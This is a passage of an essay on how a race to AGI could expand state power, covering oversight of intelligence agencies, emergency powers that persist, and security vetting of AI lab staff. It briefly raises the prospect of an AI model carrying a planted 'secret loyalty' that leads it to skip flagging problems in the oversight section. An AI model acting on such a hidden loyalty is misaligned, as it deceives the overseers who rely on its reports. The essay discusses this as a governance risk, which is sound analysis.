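Finally, AI systems could act much faster than overseers can review. American law lets the attorney general start a wiretap in an emergency and ask the court for approval within seven days. That delay is reasonable when people do the surveillance, but in seven days an AI system could watch a whole political movement and act on what it learned. A larger volume of operations would also weaken oversight. Suppose the agency in the earlier example went from 100 operations a month to 10,000 while its overseers still examined 30. The chance that they would discover a particular violation would fall from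 30% to 0.3%. To deter violations, they would have to threaten a penalty of more than 660 instead of 10.

Whether the agencies escape civilian control or a president captures them depends on who controls the AI. In Glennon's account, security officials have power over presidents largely because presidents need their knowledge. If the agencies controlled the best systems, presidents would need them even more. A president with his own AGI could analyse raw intelligence himself and question the agencies' advice. That might free elected leaders from the bureaucracy, as critics of the deep state want, but it would also make it easier for a president to capture the agencies.

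### Could AI make oversight easier?

AI could also make agencies easier to oversee. People have unrecorded conversations, forget things and lie about their motives, whereas an agency could record every instruction an AI system receives and every action it takes. Overseers could then use their own AI to read all the records. In the example above, they would examine 10,000 operations instead of 30, and even a small penalty would be enough. If this worked, it would be better monitoring than any the Church Committee's reforms created.

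Past scandals suggest that records are a reliable check on an agency only if someone outside it keeps them. In November 1986, two White House officials, Oliver North and John Poindexter, deleted thousands of emails as investigators looked into the Iran-Contra affair, a scheme to sell arms to Iran and send some of the profits to Nicaraguan rebels. Investigators recovered the messages from backup tapes. In 2005, the head of the CIA's clandestine service ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes of interrogations. The agency had held the tapes itself, so nobody outside it can now watch them.

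Overseers also have to receive the records. In 2013 The Washington Post published an internal NSA audit that counted 2,776 violations of rules or court orders in twelve months. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee that oversees the agency, did not get a copy until the newspaper asked her staff about it.

The overseers' AI would have to be independent as well as capable. If Congress and the agency used the same company's model, a secret loyalty in it would affect both, and the model might fail to flag problems in the agency's work that it had been trained to ignore in its own. The model would also need to run on computers that the agency could not access. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched a CIA-provided network that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency.

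Congress could insist on these conditions because the agencies depend on it for money. This would be easiest before the agencies relied on AGI, since officials could later argue that a new monitoring system would slow them down during the race. The overseers would also need the power to stop an operation in progress, because even a perfect record read a month later would help in a trial only if a court were still willing to hold one.

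Full records would help only if someone were willing to act on what they showed. In Feaver's model, monitoring deters an agency only if punishment follows, and a president's party may not want to punish an agency that is doing what he wants. The records would be a strong protection against an agency escaping control, which the president and Congress would both want to know about, but a weaker one against capture, which the president might already know about and approve.

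Complete records could even help a president capture an agency. If they covered human staff too, he could find out which analysts had questioned an order or looked up the law before carrying it out. The records would therefore need keepers whom the president could not easily remove. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined the phone records programme, was supposed to be independent. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to conduct most of its business.

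## Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In 1973, a Senate committee co-chaired by Frank Church reported that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency for forty years. Four declarations were still in force, issued over the bank failures of 1933, the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and the weak dollar in 1971. They gave the president access to about 470 special powers, although the fighting in Korea had stopped twenty years earlier.

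Scholars call it a ratchet when state powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. A race to AGI could start another ratchet. A president might gain powers over electricity, money and companies to beat China, and later presidents might keep them after the original reason is gone.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the federal government's growth. Lanke (2014), a blogger who admires the book, quotes the five stages of Higgs's model: precrisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality. In Higgs's account, retrenchment is never complete, because agencies and the businesses that profit from emergency programmes lobby to keep them, and the public gets used to the government's new role.

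Suppose a government starts with 100 powers, gains 60 in each crisis and gives up 40 afterwards. After three crises it has 160 powers in peacetime, as many as it had at the height of the first crisis.

Higgs's evidence runs from the depression of the 1890s to the 1980s. The Trading with the Enemy Act, passed in 1917 during the First World War, gave the president control over dealings in gold and foreign currency. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country in March 1933, twelve years after the United States had made peace with Germany. Congress introduced the withholding of income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and it is still in place. By contrast, President Grover Cleveland refused most demands for relief during the depression of the 1890s because influential people still thought relief was not the federal government's job. Higgs concludes that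 a crisis enlarges the government only when enough people already believe the government should act.

Spending figures support Higgs's theory less than one might expect. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but it was back to about 11% by 1948. Much of its later growth came from pensions and health care, including Medicare, which Congress created during the boom of 1965. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with a larger government than the United States. Higgs can reasonably reply that his theory is about how many kinds of decisions officials control, which spending does not measure well, but this makes the theory harder to test.

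The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a different argument against the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They doubt that anyone has identified a mechanism that would keep emergency restrictions on liberty in place after the emergency ends, and they point out that Americans' civil liberties have grown over the past century despite many wars. In 1918, for example, a court sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for an anti-war speech that the First Amendment would protect today.

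### When powers recede

Governments have given up some large powers. The US armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the government ended wartime rationing and most price controls over the same period. President Bush suspended a wage law after Hurricane Katrina in September 2005 and restored it within two months. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years, until President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it.

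A state can scale back its effort even after a race. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4% in 1966, at the height of the race to the Moon, to about 1% in 1975. But the Moon race had a finishing line, and it was clear when the United States had crossed it.

These powers were also expensive or unpleasant for many voters. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers demonstrated in Manila because the army was not sending them home fast enough. Congress made wartime secrecy about nuclear weapons permanent that year, but few people demonstrated against it. Emergency powers seem most likely to recede when the crisis has an obvious end and the powers burden ordinary people, and least likely when neither is true.

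### Three emergency laws

Three laws from the Cold War would probably matter most in an AGI race.

| Law | What triggers it | What it lets the president do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A presidential declaration; the act does not define an emergency | Use special powers in other laws, which he must name | After a year unless he renews the emergency, or earlier if he or Congress ends it |
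| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, 1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Freeze foreign property and block or restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest | When the emergency ends |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that something is needed for national defence, usually with no declared emergency | Put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate materials, finance production and demand information from companies | Most of its powers expire on a date set by Congress, which has extended them dozens of times |

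Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in response to Church's 1973 report. The Act ended the legal force of the old emergencies in September 1978. Fourteen months later, Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and President Carter declared a new emergency. The United States has been in at least one national emergency ever since (Little 2025, History.com).

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such "legislative vetoes", so it now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. If every member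 votes, a president needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to keep an emergency going.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Based on the status it gives for each, at least 47 were still in force on that date, and a few more may have been. President Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency. The latest renewal listed is from November 2025, almost 46 years after the declaration.

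Most of the 47 concern sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or terrorists and affect few Americans directly. That may be why they last so long, and it also makes their number a poor measure of how free Americans are.

Presidents now use emergency powers at home more often. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, found that in the first year of his second term Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any of his predecessors had in four or eight years. The count covers only executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it misses some uses of these powers. Diamond works at an environmental law centre and is a critic of the administration.

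### Why a race to AGI would suit the ratchet

A race to AGI would have no clear end like an armistice. Even after someone announced that a system had reached AGI, a rival might be six months behind, and Aguirre argues that the winner would have to stop everyone else from building it too. The government could therefore describe victory as the start of a new emergency, and in Higgs's terms the race would stay in the stage of maturity and never reach retrenchment.

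Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to respond to them and to the threat of further attacks, which had no particular end. The 2024 renewal notice, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, states that "the terrorist threat continues" but does not say what would end it.

Officials would judge the threat from a rival's AI in secret, and some of them would owe their powers to that threat. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but Kennedy's administration went ahead with a large build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons for the build-up, such as wanting missiles that could survive a Soviet first strike. Still, voters had supported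 a build-up partly because of a gap that did not exist, and they couldn't check the evidence.

A president can declare a national emergency over a rival's technological progress. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over the advances that "countries of concern", meaning China, were making in sensitive technologies, including AI. He used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese firms, and Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025. Officials could cite each new Chinese model as a reason to renew it again, and if Chinese progress stalled, they could say that the restrictions were working and should continue.

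In December 2025, Congress wrote a broader version of the president's restrictions into permanent law. This could be an example of the ratchet, with a temporary power becoming a lasting one. It could also be the proper response to a useful emergency measure, in which elected representatives debate it and pass a law. The two are hard to distinguish using Higgs's model.

The growth of state power during an AGI race could be partly reversed, as it was after the Cold War. American military spending fell from about 6% of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3% at the end of the 1990s, because the Soviet Union had collapsed. An agreement with China or a long disappointment with AI might have a similar effect. But the Cold War lasted more than forty years, and its intelligence agencies survived it.

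### Emergencies in the name of AI

So far, Trump has used emergency powers for AI mostly on electricity supply. He declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and renewed it a year later. An April 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (2025), cites a surge in demand from AI data centres and other users and directs officials to use emergency authority to keep power stations available. In May 2025, the Energy Department used an emergency power that lasts 90 days at a time to keep a Michigan coal plant open just before its owner was due to close it. The department then renewed the order more than once.

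Diamond argues that the energy emergency is a pretext. The administration said the country was short of electricity while trying to block new wind farms, and its hostility to wind power helped cancel at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned capacity, enough for almost 10 million homes. A government that mainly wanted electricity for data centres would have welcomed wind farms. This suggests that AI gives a president another justification for claiming powers that he wants for other purposes.

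The energy emergency also gave Trump more power under the Defense Production Act. The act limits a president's power to direct investment in American industry, but he can waive those limits during any national emergency. According to Diamond, Trump has used the waiver, which leaves courts no standard for judging what he does with the money. The Brennan Center lists five presidential decisions under the act on one day in April 2026, all based on the energy emergency.

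On August 26, 2026, Trump declared a separate emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. He had declared one on the same subject in May 2020, which Biden suspended for 90 days and which nobody seems to have renewed or formally ended. In the new order, Trump justifies the declaration on the grounds that AI, data centres and factories have made the country more dependent on electricity and the threat more acute (Federal Register, 2026). The Energy Department may now forbid or undo purchases of equipment linked to certain foreign entities and order utilities to isolate or remove equipment already installed, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The risk of sabotage is real and the order is not a blanket ban, but it shows how the growth of AI can become a reason to revive an old emergency.

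The US government has used or threatened to use emergency powers on AI companies only a few times. In October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training of their largest models. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, so the requirement lasted less than fifteen months. In February 2026, his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, in Lawfare). Rozenshtein thinks the act is ambiguous, so whether it allows this depends on exactly what the government demands.

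Trump has generally treated the race as a reason to leave AI companies alone. In September 2026 he promised not to stifle the industry and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with anything bad, according to ProTV's *Cine câştigă în domeniul AI, câştigă totul*, a report from Moldova. The most important American measure against China's AI industry, the ban on exporting advanced chips, also rests mainly on an ordinary law from 2018. A government can therefore race hard without relying much on emergency powers. This might change if officials came to believe the companies were too slow or too careless, and the laws they would need already exist.

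### What the courts have said

In 1952, when the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the steel mills he had seized, Justice Robert Jackson warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond notes that Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the warning in February 2026, in the most important recent ruling on these powers.

That case concerned tariffs that Trump imposed under IEEPA after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. They included 10% on imports from all trading partners and up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, but IEEPA allows a president to "regulate" imports, and Trump's lawyers argued that a tariff is a kind of regulation. On February 20 the Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs, according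 to SCOTUSblog's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump (Tariffs)*.

Trump ended those tariffs the same day. On March 24 he renewed the trade emergency for another year, though he could no longer use it for its original purpose. The ruling left IEEPA's other powers intact, including the power to block transactions, which the August order on the electric grid relies on.

Judges are much more willing to consider whether a law grants a particular power than whether an emergency exists, which they often treat as a political question for the president and Congress. Diamond writes that nearly a hundred of the powers in other laws require only a declaration, so a judge who will not examine the declaration may have nothing to examine. He wants courts to look harder when an administration has a record of bad faith, for example by holding hearings on the evidence and letting challengers see more government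 documents.

Some judges have rejected a president's claims about an emergency. A judge whom Trump had appointed blocked him from putting National Guard troops under federal control in Oregon, finding that his account of events was "simply untethered" to the facts. But those events took place on public streets, where reporters could film them. A judge who wanted to know whether China was three months from superintelligence would have to rely on classified estimates by the officials seeking emergency powers.

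Courts have also tended to be more willing to limit emergency powers after the danger has passed. In 1866, a year after the Civil War, the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open. In 1944, during World War II, it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. If a race has no clear end, judges may keep waiting for a safer moment to rule against the government.

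### Ackerman against Posner and Vermeule

In response to the September 11 attacks, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should lapse unless Congress renewed them by increasingly large majorities. A president could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of both houses would have to approve a two-month extension. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once and each further extension needs 60%.

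American emergencies already expire after a year, but presidents renew them. Ackerman would let only Congress renew them, so an emergency would end if legislators did nothing. He would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, since they have the best reason to look for abuses.

Posner and Vermeule take the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that Congress and the courts should usually defer to the president in an emergency because he has better information and can act faster and more secretly. They think laws restrain a modern president much less than lawyers imagine, but that deference does not make him a dictator because he still needs votes, public support and a reputation for telling the truth.

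If a president declared an AGI emergency and the race lasted five years, present law would require him to publish four renewal notices to keep the emergency in force. Under Ackerman's plan, Congress would have to vote to renew it 30 times, and from the seventh month on every vote would need 80%, so 21 senators or 88 representatives could end the emergency.

Even the highest threshold would do little early on. The House passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance after September 11, by 357 votes to 66, or 84%, and the Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1. But when the House voted to renew expiring parts of the act in March 2006, only 67% were in favour, so Ackerman's rule would have blocked the renewal. Congress could get around the rule by granting the same powers permanently in an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority and the president's signature, though it would have to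 do so in public.

Ackerman designed his plan for terrorist attacks, after which life is supposed to return to normal. A five-year race could be a real danger throughout, and a small minority in Congress might end the emergency for bad reasons. Posner and Vermeule's case is strong in the first weeks, when a president may have to respond to something Congress does not yet understand. It is weaker by the third year, when Congress has had time to hold hearings and write laws, unless AI is changing so fast that each month brings a new surprise.

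Any five-year period also includes at least one presidential election, which Posner and Vermeule would count as a check. But voters can punish a president only for what they know about, and much of an AGI project would be secret. A president who could do without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers would also need public support less. Posner and Vermeule's evidence that politics restrains presidents comes entirely from presidents who needed that cooperation.

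Ackerman's plan has a similar weakness. When a vote fails, the president loses his legal authority but keeps whatever he built with it. In 1946 the government could not keep its wartime army together because soldiers and their families pressed for the troops to come home. A president would face no such pressure from trained models and automated forces, and he could keep them running under his ordinary powers as commander-in-chief. The votes would matter most before those systems existed, while a president still needed emergency powers to build them.

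## Vetting and watching the people who build AGI

Emergency powers could give a government the electricity, money and companies it needs for a race, but it would also have to decide whom to trust with the results. States use personnel security rules to choose who may see their secrets and to check that those people keep them. These rules protect a project from spies, but they also let its leaders watch everyone below them. Governments have extended similar rules to people who knew no secrets.

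### How personnel security works

An American who needs classified information for work must apply for a security clearance. The form is more than 100 pages long and covers relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use, and past homes and jobs. Investigators check the answers and may interview neighbours and colleagues. Officials then weigh 13 kinds of concern, from foreign influence to heavy drinking, and resolve any doubt against the applicant.

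Officials used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. Now they rely mostly on continuous vetting, in which computers continually search criminal, financial and public records for anything new about people with clearances. Insider-threat programmes monitor what those people do at work, for instance by flagging an employee who downloads files unrelated to his job. President Obama ordered agencies to set up such programmes in 2011, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Two years later Snowden still copied a huge number of NSA files.

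People with clearances must also report foreign travel in advance and any close, continuing contact with a foreigner. These rules are easier to enforce on an engineer than on a powerful executive. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress that he had not disclosed an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a seeming violation of his security clearance". Huang says he did not know she might be an asset. He had resigned in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its board.

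### Why an AGI project would want it

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory close to superintelligence should therefore be as secure as the most secret military programmes. He wants researchers to hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, work in rooms built to block eavesdropping, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He thinks only a government could do this.

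RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or blackmailing staff, and recommends that companies give fewer people access and set up insider-threat programmes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that RAND found companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

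Security at the companies has often been lax. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The codebase's size once gave some protection, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

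AI companies are now spending heavily on protection against spies. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Its training sessions include a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground where both have brought a child (Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*).

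Former intelligence officers have more legal freedom to watch staff at a company than they had in government. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not private employers, who can usually read whatever employees write on company systems. A government that worked closely with an AI company might get much of what it wanted from the company's own monitoring.

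### The recording device at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 federal prosecutors announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. They allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room that he had no permission to enter. Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI's security staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after investigators think he installed it. On 5 October they found another recorder in a bag that also held his wallet and identification.

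OpenAI dismissed the employee and called in the FBI. It said its own AI models had helped it understand the recording device and identify him, and that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. But FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had national security implications, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

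Prosecutors argued that Alfozan should stay in jail because he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh before his arrest. His lawyers answered that he was about to have an interview for American citizenship. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held on 19 October as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

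Prosecutors later told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, and Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Prosecutors also said they had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

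*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers quickly called for tighter limits on what employees can see. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, went further and called foreigners' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Clayton, who also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said after its first meeting that companies and the government must guard against commercial and state espionage (Asianet Newsable). These calls fall short of Aschenbrenner's demand that laboratory staff hold clearances, but a conviction or a more serious charge could revive that demand.

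### What the Manhattan Project caught and missed

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and many didn't know what they had been making until they heard the news of Hiroshima. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, censors read the mail and security officers restricted travel. Army agents followed the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, because his wife, his brother and many of his friends had been communists. In June 1943 they waited outside the San Francisco home of a former girlfriend while he spent the night there. Security officers opposed his clearance, but Groves ordered them to grant it because he thought Oppenheimer essential.

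Meanwhile at least five people were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team, and Groves relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered to help Soviet agents while on leave in New York. David Greenglass was a machinist, Oscar Seborer an engineer, and George Koval worked on health and safety at other sites. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall only after the war, and the public did not learn of Seborer until 2019.

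Most of the five spies had communist sympathies, so the officers had reason to ask about politics, but many scientists who leaked no secrets had the same sympathies. Nationality would have been an even worse guide. All but Fuchs were born in the United States, and a rule against foreigners would also have excluded much of the talent that built the bomb.

After the war the government applied the same suspicion to people who had never worked on weapons. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on everyone in the federal civil service. By 1951 officials had investigated more than three million people, dismissed 212 and found no evidence of espionage, according to David McCullough's biography of Truman. Several thousand others resigned. President Eisenhower widened the grounds for dismissal in 1953, and agencies used them to drive out gay employees, whom they considered easy to blackmail.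 States, universities and private companies adopted their own tests. The legal scholar Ralph Brown estimated in 1958 that about 13.5 million Americans, a fifth of the workforce, had to pass some loyalty or security test to keep their jobs.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer advised the government on nuclear policy after the war, and in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb programme, suspended his security clearance. Most of the evidence against him concerned friendships and donations that Groves had known about ten years earlier.

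A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The board's lawyer used FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's phone and passing on his conversations with them. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing". The commission agreed, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

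Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets, which gave his opponents grounds to attack him. But his consulting contract was about to end, so protecting secrets didn't require a hearing. His opponents wanted to end his influence, and the clearance system let them do so without winning the argument about the hydrogen bomb. Someone who urged a national AGI project to slow down would be just as easy to remove, and other scientists would see the risk of speaking up.

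### From staff to society

**Employees** have the weakest protection because they have agreed to the rules. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that courts should generally not second-guess a refusal. Private laboratories have less freedom than the government to reject people because of their nationality. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to do so, as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) explains. But federal law makes an exception where a government contract requires citizenship, and the government gives clearances almost exclusively to citizens. A rule requiring clearances could therefore force out many of the researchers a racing state most needs. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Khawam and Schnabel prefer vetting based on individual risk, which would let laboratories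 keep recruiting abroad.

AI makes it much cheaper to watch employees. Older systems mostly counted downloads and searched for keywords, but a language model can read every message and judge whether its author seems resentful or short of money.

**Employees' families and contacts** have signed nothing, although the clearance form asks about them. The government normally needs a warrant to tap a spouse's phone, and in a national security case it must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. It needs no warrant to read public posts, and agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. AI could combine this information for each of an employee's friends, a job that once took an investigator weeks. Chatbot conversations add a new kind of record. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors quote questions about hiding a recorder that came from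 an account associated with Alfozan's wife.

Vetting extends next to suppliers, because a spy working for one could tamper with chips or cooling equipment. The government's power to vet suppliers' workers comes mainly from its contracts, so a company can avoid this vetting by not selling to the project. The Defense Production Act weakens that protection because it lets the government require companies to fill its orders. Checking every technician in a long supply chain used to be too expensive, but AI could make it routine.

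Foreign governments sometimes encourage protest movements, so officials have a reason to look at critics of the project too. The Church Committee found that the FBI and CIA had gone from hunting foreign agents to watching protesters. The First Amendment protects criticism, and the Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from keeping records of how people use that freedom unless a law allows it or the records are part of authorised law enforcement. These limits are hard to enforce. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs could show only that it discouraged them from speaking. AI would make the largest difference in watching critics, because most of the material is public and the main obstacle was the number of people needed to read it.

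**Journalists** become targets when officials investigate a leak. In early 2013 the Justice Department secretly obtained records of calls made in April and May 2012 on more than 20 phone lines used by the Associated Press. The Supreme Court confirmed in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that the government can almost never stop a newspaper from publishing. But no federal law gives reporters a general right to protect their sources, and in 2025 the department withdrew its policy against seizing their records. An AI system could compare a reporter's calls with the project's access logs and identify the likely source in minutes.

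### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a project has 100,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Suppose also that an AI system reads everything the employees write at work, and flags 99% of the spies and 1% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten spies, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest employees, so someone it flags has only about a 1% chance of being a spy.

If a project gave the same test to a million people and there were still only ten spies, it would get about 10,000 false alarms for ten true ones, and the chance that a flagged person is a spy would fall to 0.1%. A project could quickly reach a million people by testing friends and relatives too, since 20,000 employees with 50 each would be enough if none overlapped. If spies were as common among friends and relatives as among the staff, there would be 100 of them and the chance would stay at 1%, but most spies will be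 among people with access to the secrets.

Real tests are much less accurate than this one. In 2003 the National Research Council did a similar calculation for polygraphs, which the CIA and NSA use to screen staff. It assumed ten spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient setting would fail only about 40 innocent people but let eight spies pass.

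A second, equally accurate test would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about ten if it made its mistakes independently. In practice two tests often make the same mistakes because both react to the same facts, such as a brother in Shanghai. It would also be sensible for investigators to treat a flag as a reason to look further, not as proof. But with AI doing the work, an agency could investigate all 10,000 people, searching their private lives for no good reason.

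### The case for strict vetting

Spies are a real danger to AI companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors have charged three other engineers with taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending data to places including Iran, according to the department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Theft of an AI model's weights would be worse than any of these cases, because nobody could take the stolen copy back.

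Weak security can also damage a political order. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask their critics, so poor vetting at a company exposed people whom surveillance threatens. Fuchs's arrest became public in February 1950, days before Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department. If investigators had caught Fuchs in 1944, McCarthy's story would have been less convincing. Vetting might also catch an engineer who planned to give a model a secret loyalty.

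Defenders add that cleared staff choose their jobs and know the rules. This is a good answer for most secret work but would be weaker for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside its project could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. Researchers who refused to be watched would then have to leave the field. Staff consent also cannot justify watching their relatives or critics.

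The strongest argument for vetting therefore supports strict rules for the few people with access to weights and critical code. It supports wider vetting much less, and the false-alarm calculation also favors keeping the group small. Even strict rules do little to constrain the project's leader if the security office reports to him.

### What protects whistleblowers

An insider-threat system can't easily distinguish a spy from someone gathering evidence of a crime by the project's leaders, since both may copy files they don't need for their work. If machines did most of the project's work, the few remaining people who could raise an alarm would also be the most closely watched.

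An American intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes a credible complaint to the agency's head to send to Congress. The law forbids agencies to punish employees for doing this, including by revoking their clearances. It doesn't protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper, and a defendant under the Espionage Act cannot argue that the public needed to know. The official route also depends on people whom the president can dismiss. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that it existed, and Trump dismissed him the following April.

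Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for a state AGI project that would have to resolve technical staff's safety concerns, not just record them. A representative would speak for the dissenter, who could stay anonymous. Her proposal would also protect anyone who reasonably believed a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a lower bar than the "substantial and specific danger" that current law requires. The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, but it has no power to resolve the concerns it receives. When about a thousand diplomats used it in 2017 to oppose Trump's travel ban, his spokesman said they should "get with the program" or leave.

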